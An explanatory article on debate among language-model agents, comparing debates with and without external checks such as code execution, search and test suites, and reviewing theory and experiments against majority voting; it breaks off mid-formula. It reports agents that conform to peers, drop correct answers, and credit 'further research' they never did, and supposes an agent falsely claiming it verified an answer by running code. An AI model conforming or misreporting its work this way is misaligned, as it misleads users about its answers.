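# Debate among language-model agents with and without external verification

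## What grounded and ungrounded debate are

Multi-agent debate is a method for answering questions with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several copies of a model, called agents, each answer the same question. Each agent then receives the others' answers and writes a new one, and after a few rounds a vote or a final model decides the answer. In an ungrounded debate, the agents have only the question, what they learned in training and each other's messages. In a grounded debate, at least one agent can also check something while the debate runs, for example by running a program or looking up a document.

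Checking seems like it should help, but this is hard to test because a group of agents with tools differs from a single model in several ways at once: it has tools, its agents discuss the question, and it uses far more computation on each question. Any of these could raise or lower the share of right answers.

### How a debate runs

The procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2023. One of its examples is a school math problem: to find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

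Two agents first work on the problem separately. Agent 2 subtracts 35 from 175 to get 140 rubies, doubles that to get 280 emeralds, and adds up all the gems to get 595. Agent 1 writes x for the number of rubies and 2(x − 35) for the emeralds, which subtracts the 35 in the wrong place and gives a total of 3x + 105. It then overlooks that x can be worked out from the problem, tries a few values, and settles on x = 40, for 225 gems.

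Now the software pastes each agent's full reply into the other's prompt and asks for an updated response that takes the other solution into account. The agents get no other feedback, such as whether their answers are correct. In the second round Agent 1 gets the rubies right (140) but still takes 35 off the emeralds, and arrives at 560. Agent 2 stays at 595. In the third round Agent 1 switches to 595, and the debate ends in agreement. When agents still disagree at the end, Du and colleagues take the majority answer.

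But Agent 1's last message only states agreement with the agent who found 595, and contains no new working. It is hard to tell from the transcript alone whether the argument persuaded Agent 1 or Agent 1 just went along. Du and colleagues did find their agents rather "agreeable", perhaps because of how companies train chatbots on human feedback.

When two agents debated where the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born, one first answered Spain and the other Cuba. A round later, both answered Cuba and credited "further research", though neither had any means of doing research. Cuba is correct, but the same procedure could have produced equally confident agreement on Spain. Du and colleagues note that the answer on which agents converge need not be true.

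Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Their own criteria require two or more AI agents that discuss the same task and can oppose each other over several rounds. This excludes one-way feedback and a single model reflecting on its own work. Of the 151 designs in those studies, only 6.0% let agents retrieve outside knowledge. The share with a "verifier" role was also 6.0%, but a verifier may be just another model told to look for errors, so that figure is weak evidence of outside checks. Ungrounded debate was the norm at least until July 2025, when their literature search ended.

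### The other meaning of debate

"Debate" has an older use in AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game for training AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues state explicitly that whether this holds in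 a given setting is an empirical question.

Judged debate and multi-agent debate treat a change of answer in opposite ways. In a judged debate, if Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she has conceded and should lose. In the multi-agent procedure of Du and colleagues, an agent that drops its answer for a better one is following the prompt. Success depends on whether the judge's verdict is right in a judged debate, and on whether the group's final answer is right in a multi-agent debate.

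Judges today are often models themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic argues that the solution is right or wrong, and a weaker model decides whether it is correct. The critic is free to agree with the solution, so neither model has to defend a position it would not otherwise take.

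Judged debates can also be grounded or ungrounded. The distinction matters because, as Irving and colleagues observe in their 2018 paper, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

### What outside checks supply

External verification means a check whose result does not come from the debating models' own text. This definition is narrower than the one in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which counts criticism from another model as external feedback, alongside tools and humans. That broader definition doesn't suit debate, because every message would count as an external check. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separates tool-based criticism from debate among models, with good reason. Models with the same biases tend to produce a redundant consensus, and no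 amount of internal criticism can identify information that the model never had. A formal version of this point is that agents who all hold the same evidence cannot add information by exchanging messages.

Search and retrieval can supply information the agents lack. They could settle where Lozano-Pérez was born even if no agent had encountered that fact before. But a retrieved page is still someone's claim, and it can be wrong or out of date.

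Code execution supplies reliable computation. In the gem problem, Python will always add 175 + 140 + 280 correctly. But if Agent 1 had typed in its own formula with x = 40, Python would have returned 225, and Agent 1 could then have told the group that it had verified its answer by running code. Running code catches arithmetic errors, but it catches a misread question only if someone writes a program that tests the reading.

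Test suites and proof checkers go further by returning a verdict on a candidate answer. A test suite runs a submitted program on inputs for which the right outputs are known. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Huang and colleagues call the code executor a perfect verifier when a programming problem clearly specifies the intended behavior, and its error messages help with repairing the program. The specification matters because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test covers, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

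An agent can misinterpret even a correct result. Tayal and colleagues describe models that get an accurate error report and then blame the wrong part of the program. They also note that tools add delay and engineering work, and that many questions have no checker.

Research on tools and research on debate developed largely separately. *Tool-MAD* (2026), which presents a system where agents with tools debate factual claims, criticizes tool-using systems for overwhelmingly relying on a single agent, while *DART* (2025) objects that debate methods have mostly left tools out. In DART, disagreement between agents triggers the tool calls, so the agents check the points on which the group is unsure.

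### Accurate, faithful and truth-tracking answers

Suppose agents must name the city where a French company has its head office. The company moved from Lyon to Paris last month, but the business directory the agents can search still lists Lyon. An agent that answers Lyon is faithful to its evidence but wrong. An agent that ignores the directory and answers Paris, because most large French companies are there, is right, but it would have given the same answer if the company had stayed in Lyon. An agent tracks the truth if it finds the company's new registration, answers Paris because of it, and would have answered Lyon if the registration had listed Lyon.

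The gap between faithful and accurate shows up in practice. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of 230 financial tasks from NashNova Research, comes with an audit that compares each claim in an agent's answer with the record of what its tools returned. If a tool returns a wrong figure and the agent repeats it, the claim still counts as grounded. Between 43% and 91% of the claims without support in the record were nonetheless true. The grounding rate alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent's answers are accurate.

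### The four-condition comparison

If a grounded debate beats a single model, the gain could come from the tools, the discussion, or the two together. Separating these effects requires testing a single agent and a debate, each with and without tools, on the same questions.

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, ran something close to this on data cleaning. A model reads a messy table and writes a list of cleaning operations, and its score is the share of operations that target columns the table really has. In the debate, a critic challenges the list and the first model revises it. These are the scores for Claude 4 Sonnet:

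| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Debate with a critic | 0.743 | 0.817 |

Parmar and colleagues put a different number in the last cell, 0.867. That system has an additional rule, under which the first model acts only on objections that cite specific evidence in the data. Since no other cell has the rule, 0.817 is the better figure for isolating the effect of code. (The task sets also differ slightly between cells, so a gap of one or two points means little.)

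Access to code raises the debate's score from 0.743 to 0.817, but a single agent with no critic and no code scored 0.814. Without that baseline, readers couldn't see that debate with code scores only 0.003 higher than one agent working alone without tools.

Without a result for a single agent with code, a reader could attribute the whole gain of the system that scored 0.867 to Python. The single agent's score of 0.801 rules that out here. The more common worry is that a study will attribute a tool's benefit to discussion, which happens when the tool would also help a single agent but the study gives it only to the debaters.

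The critic lowered the score by seven points when it had only text, and adding code reversed the drop. Leaving out the debate without code hides this and makes the critic look harmless, at 0.817 against 0.814. Researchers who never ran the debate with code would conclude that debate hurts and code is useless, and would have no reason to try them together.

### Majority vote and matched compute

The four cells still leave out computation. A debate makes many model calls where a single agent makes one, and extra calls help even if the agents never communicate. The simplest way to use them is to sample several independent answers and take the most common one, which is called majority voting or self-consistency. This works when right answers tend to match each other more often than wrong ones do.

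Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote on grade-school math, using a 2023 version of ChatGPT. One agent scored 77%, a vote over three agents 81%, and a debate 85%. But the debate used more responses than the vote, which used three. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full set of 1,319 problems, giving both methods the same number of responses. With six responses each, debate scored 83.2% and the vote 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. The models are long out of date, but unequal response counts can still skew comparisons between debate and voting.

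*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audits nine published studies, many of which compare a multi-agent system with one greedy pass, a single answer in which the model takes the most likely next word at each step. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where the multi-agent system beat a greedy pass, it lost that advantage against a baseline that drew several samples. In one study, averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single run scored 0.670, a five-agent debate 0.715, and a vote over the same agents' opening answers 0.747. The debate scored 4.5 points above the single run but about 3 points below the vote. Most of the nine studies were designed as skeptical audits, so these counts don't estimate how often debate fails in general.

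Matched compute means giving each method about the same number of model calls or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Calls alone understate the cost of debate, because agents also reread each other's messages. For K agents and T rounds, counting the opening answers as a round and assuming that each agent reads only the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi puts the equivalent number of independent samples at

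k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as nine samples, not six. The match need not be exact. To show that debate adds something, the baseline must use at least as much compute as the debate; to show that it adds nothing over a vote, a baseline that uses no more is enough.

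Whether groups of agents beat single agents can depend a good deal on what the comparison holds equal. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) equalized the number of reasoning tokens, and single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require several linked facts. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) matched compute budgets and tuned each method's settings, and the multi-agent systems did better. The best of them used a mixture of agents instead of debate, with some models proposing answers and another combining them.

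This changes the top row of the table for grounded debate, where the fair baseline is a set of agents that never see each other's work, have the same tools, make about the same number of tool calls, and vote at the end. Parmar and colleagues' single agent doesn't meet that standard, since it used 3,281 tokens per task while even the text-only debate used 14,056. Voting also works poorly for lists of cleaning operations, because two good lists rarely match word for word. Du and colleagues skipped the vote on biographies for much the same reason. For such free-form answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a different baseline, in which one additional model call reads all the independent attempts and selects or merges them, using the same total number of tokens as the debate.

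## What theory predicts

The best-known mathematical model of multi-agent debate predicts that discussion alone does not, on average, change agents' accuracy. The model, from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), represents an agent's belief as a set of counts that grows as the agent reads other agents' answers.

### Why reading answers leaves expected belief unchanged

Take a question with two possible answers. An agent's belief works like a bag with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right with probability 3/5, or 0.6. (In the full model the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent first draws a probability for each answer. Averaged over that draw, the chance of each answer is still its share of the counts.)

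After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it reads. Suppose three identical agents read each other's answers and reread their own. Each adds three balls to its five:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average 0.6, which is where they started.

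The same happens with any numbers. An agent with S balls and belief p in the right answer has pS balls for that answer. If it reads n answers from agents whose average belief is also p, it can expect to add np more. Its expected new belief is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, which means its expected next value is always its current value, as with a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. A debate can still move sharply toward or away from the right answer, but these shifts cancel out on average.

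The result holds only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. If each agent reads only its neighbors in a ring, the condition can fail after one round, because the agents have then seen different answers. For unlike agents, Choi and colleagues show that the group's average belief still stays constant if all agents read each other and all the bags hold the same number of balls.

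The theorem is about the belief of individual agents, but a vote can be right more often than any one of them. The majority is right 64.8% of the time with three independent agents of belief 0.6, and 68.3% of the time with five. With enough agents, the vote is almost certain to be right, as long as the right answer is more likely than any other single answer. In the example above, a vote taken after one round of debate would be right 64.2% of the time, slightly less often than a vote taken before it, because the agents have all added the same three balls and now tend to err together.

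### Does accuracy stay constant in practice?

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B, through five rounds on seven benchmarks and tracked the average accuracy of the individual agents. They describe the curves as essentially flat, and many are. Qwen scored 0.802 on professional medicine in both round 1 and round 5, and went from 0.790 to 0.787 on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. But its accuracy fell from 0.774 to 0.729 on grade-school math, and on formal logic it fell in every round, from 0.494 to 0.405. A martingale can drift by chance, but four consecutive falls totaling nine points look more like harm.

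The debaters' round-1 figures also seem too low to be a starting point. Single Qwen agents averaged 0.814 on the arithmetic questions, while the debaters' round-1 figure on the same questions is 0.540. On grade-school math, the two figures are 0.871 and 0.774. "Round 1" probably means the state after the agents had already read each other's answers once. If so, the first exchange lowered accuracy sharply on these two benchmarks, and accuracy levelled off only afterwards.

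A more direct check gave results closer to the prediction. Starting from a given point in a debate on formal logic, Choi and colleagues ran the next round five times and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy just before it. Across six comparisons, the gap was between 0.5 and 2.3 percentage points, although these debates used the ring arrangement, where the theorem doesn't strictly apply. So the martingale is a decent first approximation for small models once the debate is under way, but it doesn't describe what happens in the first exchange.

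### What a checker changes

Suppose an agent believes its answer with probability 0.6 and has a checker that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 such answers, 60 are right and 54 of those pass, while 40 are wrong and 8 of those pass. So 54 of the 62 answers that pass are right, and a pass should raise the agent's belief to about 0.87. Of the 38 that fail, 6 are right, so a failure should lower it to about 0.16.

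If the answer is right, the expected belief in it after the check is 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.16, or about 0.80. If it is wrong, the expected belief is about 0.30. The checker moves belief toward the truth because its result depends on whether the answer is right. In the count model, reading peers' answers leaves the expected belief in the right answer at 0.6.

Accuracy also improves. If there are only two possible answers, and the agent keeps its answer when it passes and switches when it fails, it is right in 54 + 32 = 86 cases out of 100, up from 60. With more possible answers, a failure is a reason to keep looking but doesn't identify the right answer.

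Choi and colleagues tested something close to a perfect checker. In their "oracle" debate, the software compares each answer with the answer key, and an agent that gets the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was 0.829, compared with 0.708 for ordinary debate and 0.769 for a majority vote without debate. The method only works on questions with known answers, but it gives a rough idea of how much more accurate debate could be.

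How an agent reports a check also matters. Suppose one of three agents runs the checker, gets a pass, and moves to 0.87 while the other two stay at 0.6. If it tells the others only its answer, then in the count model, that answer counts as one ball like any other. After a round, the two uninformed agents have an expected belief of about 0.63, the informed agent has fallen to about 0.80, and the group's average is still 0.69. If the agent instead shares the test result, and the others know how reliable the checker is, all three can go straight to 0.87.

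### When every agent uses the same checker

Suppose five agents run the same test suite on the same program. The suite gives the same result every time, so together they learn only as much as one agent would. After five passes their belief should still be 0.87. An agent that treats the passes as independent will multiply its odds by 4.5 (0.9/0.2) each time and end up with a belief of 0.9996.

The suite passes 20% of wrong answers, and 40% of the answers are wrong, so the whole group will endorse a wrong answer on 8% of questions. Adding agents does not lower this rate. Five checkers that err independently would all pass a given wrong answer only once in 3,125 times. With two possible answers, a group that follows the majority of five independent checks is right about 97% of the time, compared with 86% for a group with one shared checker, however many agents consult it.

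*TRACE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the agents: when their errors are correlated, their agreement provides almost no information unless something else, such as an outside ruling, supports it. Adding an agent helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the others'. As in the checker example, an outside ruling also counts only once if every agent relies on the same one. Even if five agents each write their own tests, all five sets may contain the same mistake if the agents are copies of one model that has misread the specification.

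### Information that later messages cannot restore

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) gives a more general argument that doesn't assume that agents count answers. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose agents receive a company's registration record, which lists its city and the date it moved there. Their first messages mention the city but not the date. If every later message depends only on earlier messages, an agent can still guess the date, but it can't base the guess on the date in the record.

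Write E for the evidence, O⁰ for the agents' first messages, O¹ for the next round, and so on. Shin models an ordinary debate as a chain in which each round depends on E only through the round before it:

E → O⁰ → O¹ → O² → …

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ),

where I is mutual information. The proof is short. The agents write Oᵗ⁺¹ from Oᵗ alone, so the two rounds together contain no more information about E than Oᵗ does. And Oᵗ⁺¹ by itself can't contain more than the two together.

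Shin lists four conditions: the agents share one set of model parameters, they receive the evidence only once, each round depends only on the previous round and the parameters, and the procedure combines all agents' outputs in the same way. The inequality requires only that the rounds form a chain, and Shin accepts that mixing different models in one debate doesn't raise the limit.

A round that merges different sets of messages into one, as a summary or a vote does, can lose information about the evidence. Shin also argues that it always does, which is too strong, since a summary that drops only greetings loses none. A vote usually loses a lot, because a tally that picks one of K verdicts can contain at most log₂K bits, or about 1.6 bits for three verdicts, however long the evidence was. That is enough to state the right verdict, but the reasons behind it are lost. Shin argues that debate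 can stay accurate while losing its connection to the evidence, which a separate score for evidential support is meant to detect.

The counterpart for grounded debate has a different update. Agents keep everything written so far and add a new passage, A, that they write with direct access to the evidence:

Oᵗ⁺¹ = (Oᵗ, Aᵗ⁺¹).

Now I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≥ I(E; Oᵗ), so the record never loses information about the evidence. This guarantee is weak because adding text to a record that deletes nothing can't reduce the information in it, even if the new text is gibberish. Information rises only if the new passage contains something about the evidence that the record lacked. The guarantee no longer holds if agents overwrite their old messages, and it doesn't ensure that the final answer uses what is in the record.

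The guarantee also doesn't make answers true, since an outdated business directory stays wrong however often agents consult it. Mutual information is equally high whether an agent reliably reports its evidence correctly or reliably reports the opposite.

### Agents reread the question, and they compute

The closed chain does not describe real debates in which agents can reread the evidence. The debate prompt of Choi and colleagues repeats the question in every round, so if the question includes the evidence, such as a passage to interpret, the agents can reread it each time. Shin states that the bound does not cover these debates. The bound applies best when agents see a document once and then see only each other's summaries.

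Agents can also draw on what they learned in training. In the debate about Lozano-Pérez's birthplace, an agent could have recalled Cuba in round two after failing to in round one. The bound limits what messages can contain about the evidence supplied at the start, but it doesn't cover facts the model recalls later.

The more important objection is that a limit on information doesn't limit how much agents can work out from the information they have. In Du and colleagues' gem problem, the question fully determined the answer, but one agent still got it wrong at first.

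Factoring is a clearer example. The number 8,633 determines its factors, so an agent that announces 89 × 97 adds no information in the information-theoretic sense. But finding the factors by hand takes dozens of trial divisions, while confirming them takes one multiplication. If one agent finds them, the others can check the result themselves and have good reason to adopt it. Debate can help on questions like this, where a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognize. The count model leaves this out because it adds one ball for a convincing derivation, just as it does for a guess.

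### Conditions under which talk alone helps

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) models messages as evidence of varying strength. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) restates that paper's theorems and reconciles them with the martingale.

In this model, an agent reads a message and considers how likely that message would be if each possible answer were correct. Suppose four agents answer Spain with vague reasons, and one answers Cuba and describes the person's childhood there. Suppose also that each vague message is 1.2 times as likely if Spain is correct as if Cuba is, and that the detailed message is 10 times as likely if Cuba is correct as if Spain is. A vote picks Spain, but an agent that starts undecided and weighs the messages favors Cuba by 10/1.2⁴, or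 nearly 5 to 1.

Hu and colleagues call a response a correct seed if it fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. They prove that, given such a seed and some further conditions, debate can be right more often than a vote on the opening answers. Yoa and colleagues conclude that both theories hold, but under different conditions. Debate neither helps nor hurts when agents are interchangeable, and it helps when one of them has a stronger signal than the rest.

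A made-up childhood in Spain would work just as well in the other direction, because agents without outside checks have trouble telling a remembered detail from an invented one. The theorems also assume that the agents' messages are independent given the underlying truth or concept, and copies of one model are likely to violate this assumption. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) analyzes debate in a similar way and finds that repeated, mutually consistent answers quickly come to dominate. This strengthens correct ideas when the answers are diverse, but entrenches shared misconceptions when they are correlated.

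Agents could use confidence to decide whom to trust. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change the count model to weight each answer by the agent's stated confidence. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and agents give right answers with an average confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5. Right answers then carry 71% of the weight (0.48 out of 0.68), so a belief of 0.6 in the right answer tends to rise. Zhu and colleagues prove that this belief rises in expectation whenever agents are more confident on average when they are right. It falls if they are more confident when they are wrong.

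Some evidence suggests that models have usable confidence signals. On a set of competition math problems, Yoa and colleagues looked at the probability a model gave to the least certain token of its answer. When that probability was at least 0.99, the answer was right 85.5% of the time, and when it was below 0.50, the answer was right 50.9% of the time. Stated confidence is less reliable, so Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to report their confidence accurately and to take account of the confidence other agents report. The training rewarded right answers and so required an answer key, which means that outside verification took place before the debate began. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) similarly adds to the count model a private critique, which each agent carries out after reading its peers' answers. Expected belief rises if training has made that critique favor the truth.

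Zhu and colleagues sampled ten opening answers and chose five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised coverage, the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer, from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Their theorem that diversity helps assumes that a debate with more distinct opening answers is at least as likely to succeed, which isn't always true. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, five random picks contain four right answers on average, while the diverse selection contains three. In the plain count model, this lowers the expected belief from 0.8 to 0.6 if the starting belief matches those shares.

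Diversity therefore helps only to the extent that the group can recognize a right answer once an agent has proposed it. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that under the same protocol, Qwen2.5-3B gained little over voting, while the newer Qwen3-4B gained persistently. In one setup, debate beat voting, but at least one agent proposed the right answer on more questions than the group answered correctly. A checker would be useful on the questions where the group had the right answer among its proposals but didn't choose it.

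In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms. Over five rounds, each agent read one neighbor's output and reported probabilities. In many runs, the probability of the right disease rose above the highest value any agent had started with, without any outside evidence. Classical models in which people average their opinions can't produce this, since an average never exceeds its largest input.

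Pokharel and Dantu propose that each agent has a hidden anchor, an internal belief that its first answer didn't fully express. Each round moves the agent partly toward its neighbor and partly toward this anchor. If three agents start at 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 but all have anchors at 0.7, they will rise past 0.4 together. To test the idea, Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from some runs and used them to predict the changes in others. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchors explained 44% of the variation in the new runs, against about 5% for simple averaging. For Qwen3-32B, they did no better than averaging (8% against 10%), and for gpt-oss-20b they did much worse.

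These runs are consistent with the martingale. In the count model, three agents at 0.6 can also all move to 0.75 if they happen to answer correctly. A rise in the average over many runs would contradict the martingale, but an anchor produces such a rise only if it is closer to the truth than the agents' opening answers. The model doesn't guarantee this, and an anchor on the wrong disease would pull the group away from the truth. The agents also reread the symptoms every round, so the anchor may partly reflect a second look at the case.

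### What running code adds

The arguments so far concern how agents judge answers. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that tools expand the range of answers a model can produce at all. They give two proofs, one about access and one about length.

The first proof uses a problem whose solution includes a string of m random bits that only an outside "oracle" can supply. The oracle always returns the same string for the same input, but no formula connects the two. A model with access can query the oracle, while a model without access has to guess. Guessing divides the chance of producing the solution by 2ᵐ, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. So for any minimum success rate above zero, however low, there is a problem that the model with access solves more often than that and the model without access doesn't. The model with access can also do anything the other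 can, because it can ignore the oracle.

The proof is sound, but the oracle it assumes is an unusual tool. It is more like a database or a search engine, which contain facts that cannot be worked out by reasoning, than a Python interpreter. A model with unlimited time and paper could work through any program by hand.

The second proof deals with code directly. Suppose a problem requires checking every number up to ten million. A program can do this with a loop of a few dozen tokens, and raising the limit to ten billion adds almost no tokens. A model that reasons in text has to write out each check. For any token limit, a large enough problem makes the written checks too long to fit, while the program still fits. Lin and Xu make the same comparison for solving large systems of equations, where one line of code replaces a number of written steps that grows with the cube of the number of unknowns.

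This second theorem is about methods rather than problems. A model asked to add all the whole numbers from one to ten million doesn't need a loop, because a short formula gives the answer. Code helps when no such shortcut exists or the model can't find one. Lin and Xu also count the tool's inputs and outputs toward the token limit, so using code to solve a system of a thousand equations with a thousand unknowns saves tokens only if the program can load or generate the million coefficients without the model typing them in. The proof covers token limits but not the time limits of a real interpreter.

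A model may also fail at a problem it is able to solve. In the theorem, a model with tools can do everything it could do without them only because it is free not to use them, and a real model may use them badly. The single agent that Parmar and colleagues tested on data cleaning scored slightly lower with code than without it.

Both proofs compare one model that has a tool with one that doesn't, and neither involves a second agent. The same argument about length shows that a text-only debate could do little to make up the difference. Three agents that each write three messages produce about nine times as many tokens as a single answer, which is enough to write out a calculation nine times as long. A model with a tool can make a loop run a million times longer by adding a few digits to the code.

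## Controlled experiments on debate without tools

Without tools, debate usually beats a single answer but not a majority vote over the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues reported this for grade-school math in 2023. Researchers have since repeated the comparison with newer models and other tasks, and some have added controls that show how much the agents' messages contribute.

### Debate against a vote

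The broadest test comes from Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, who used 23 models, most of them small, whose weights anyone can download. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, which takes nine responses. The control was a vote over nine independent responses from the same model. These are the average scores, in percent, on 100 questions per task:

| | One agent | Debate | Nine-sample vote |
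|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school math | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

On the three harder tasks, debate beat a single agent by 3 to 7 points, but the vote did about as well or better. The only significant difference between debate and the vote was on commonsense questions, where the vote scored 2.3 points higher. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

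In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before the agents read anything from each other to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat through the fifth round.

Ferreira and colleagues nearly reported a larger deficit for debate. In one set of comparisons, debate initially trailed the vote by 1.84 points. Some of the models write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and their debates filled the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which the software marked wrong. Reruns with a larger window reduced the gap to 0.06 points. Other studies that report a small loss for debate among long-reasoning models could have the same problem.

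Mixing models is a popular way to improve debate, since different models should make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each debate with a vote over nine samples from the same three models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower than the vote, and 0.93 points lower on a second set of questions. Mixing models can still be worthwhile, but a vote provides the benefit without discussion.

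Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting by total tokens, using five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 hard multiple-choice questions. Debate scored 56.7% with about 19,600 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 6.5-point advantage for the vote to a 3.5-point advantage for debate, so debate may have a small advantage that this test was too small to detect.

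Debate does worst when reading and reasoning have to share a small token limit. Suppose each agent has 2,000 tokens, the question takes up 200, and each message from another agent takes up 300. With three agents, each reads 800 tokens and has 1,200 left to reason with. With six agents, each has 300 left, while an agent that just votes still has 1,800. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) tested 980 combinations of model, task, token limit and group size under this kind of shared limit. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the limit was generous, so the 93% partly reflects how many tight limits the study included.

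### Do the other agents' messages help?

If debate ties with voting, the messages could be useless, or they could help about as much as extra samples would. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) used two controls to distinguish these possibilities. In its debates, ten copies of a model answered a question, revised twice after reading the other nine agents' answers, and then voted. In the first control, the agents instead read solutions to unrelated problems. In the second, each agent saw only its own previous answer. Both controls kept the two revisions and the final vote.

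The math problems were grade-school questions with the numbers replaced by large, unusual ones, and the academic questions came from difficult subjects such as college physics. Accuracy is in percent:

| | Debate | Unrelated solutions | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, math | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
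| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, academic | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in all six rows and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The first row is the most reliable because it covers 1,017 problems, while the others cover 100 each. Neither Llama result is statistically significant.

Solutions to unrelated problems helped Qwen more than solutions to the problem it was solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the unrelated solutions were coherent and may have demonstrated useful arithmetic steps. In a similar control by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents read messages about a different question and reached 55.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% in the real debate. In both experiments, relevant messages had little or no benefit over irrelevant ones.

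The good results for revising alone don't mean that models are good at correcting themselves. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own grade-school math answers twice, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. The accuracy of Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents rose from 25.6% for a single answer to 61.0% after two revisions, but the second figure also includes a vote among ten agents. On the math problems, each agent could write only 350 tokens per turn, so a second turn may have let it finish work that the limit had cut short.

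### Right answers dropped and wrong answers fixed

Final accuracy does not show how much the agents change their answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the opening answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell after debate in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions, despite the extra computation. In the worst case, a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents dropped from 40% to 28% on academic questions.

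Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising the agents a payoff for correct answers didn't significantly reduce these changes, which became more common in many cases.

Some groups improved, but all five gains of three points or more came in mixed groups that still scored below their best member working alone. The largest gain, from 57.8% to 63.4% on academic questions, was in a group that included GPT-4o-mini, which scored 82.6% alone.

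Whether a round of debate raises or lowers the agents' average accuracy depends on two rates and a starting point. Write p for the share of agents that are right, d for the share of right agents that drop their answer, and f for the share of wrong agents that fix theirs. One round changes p by

(1 − p)f − pd,

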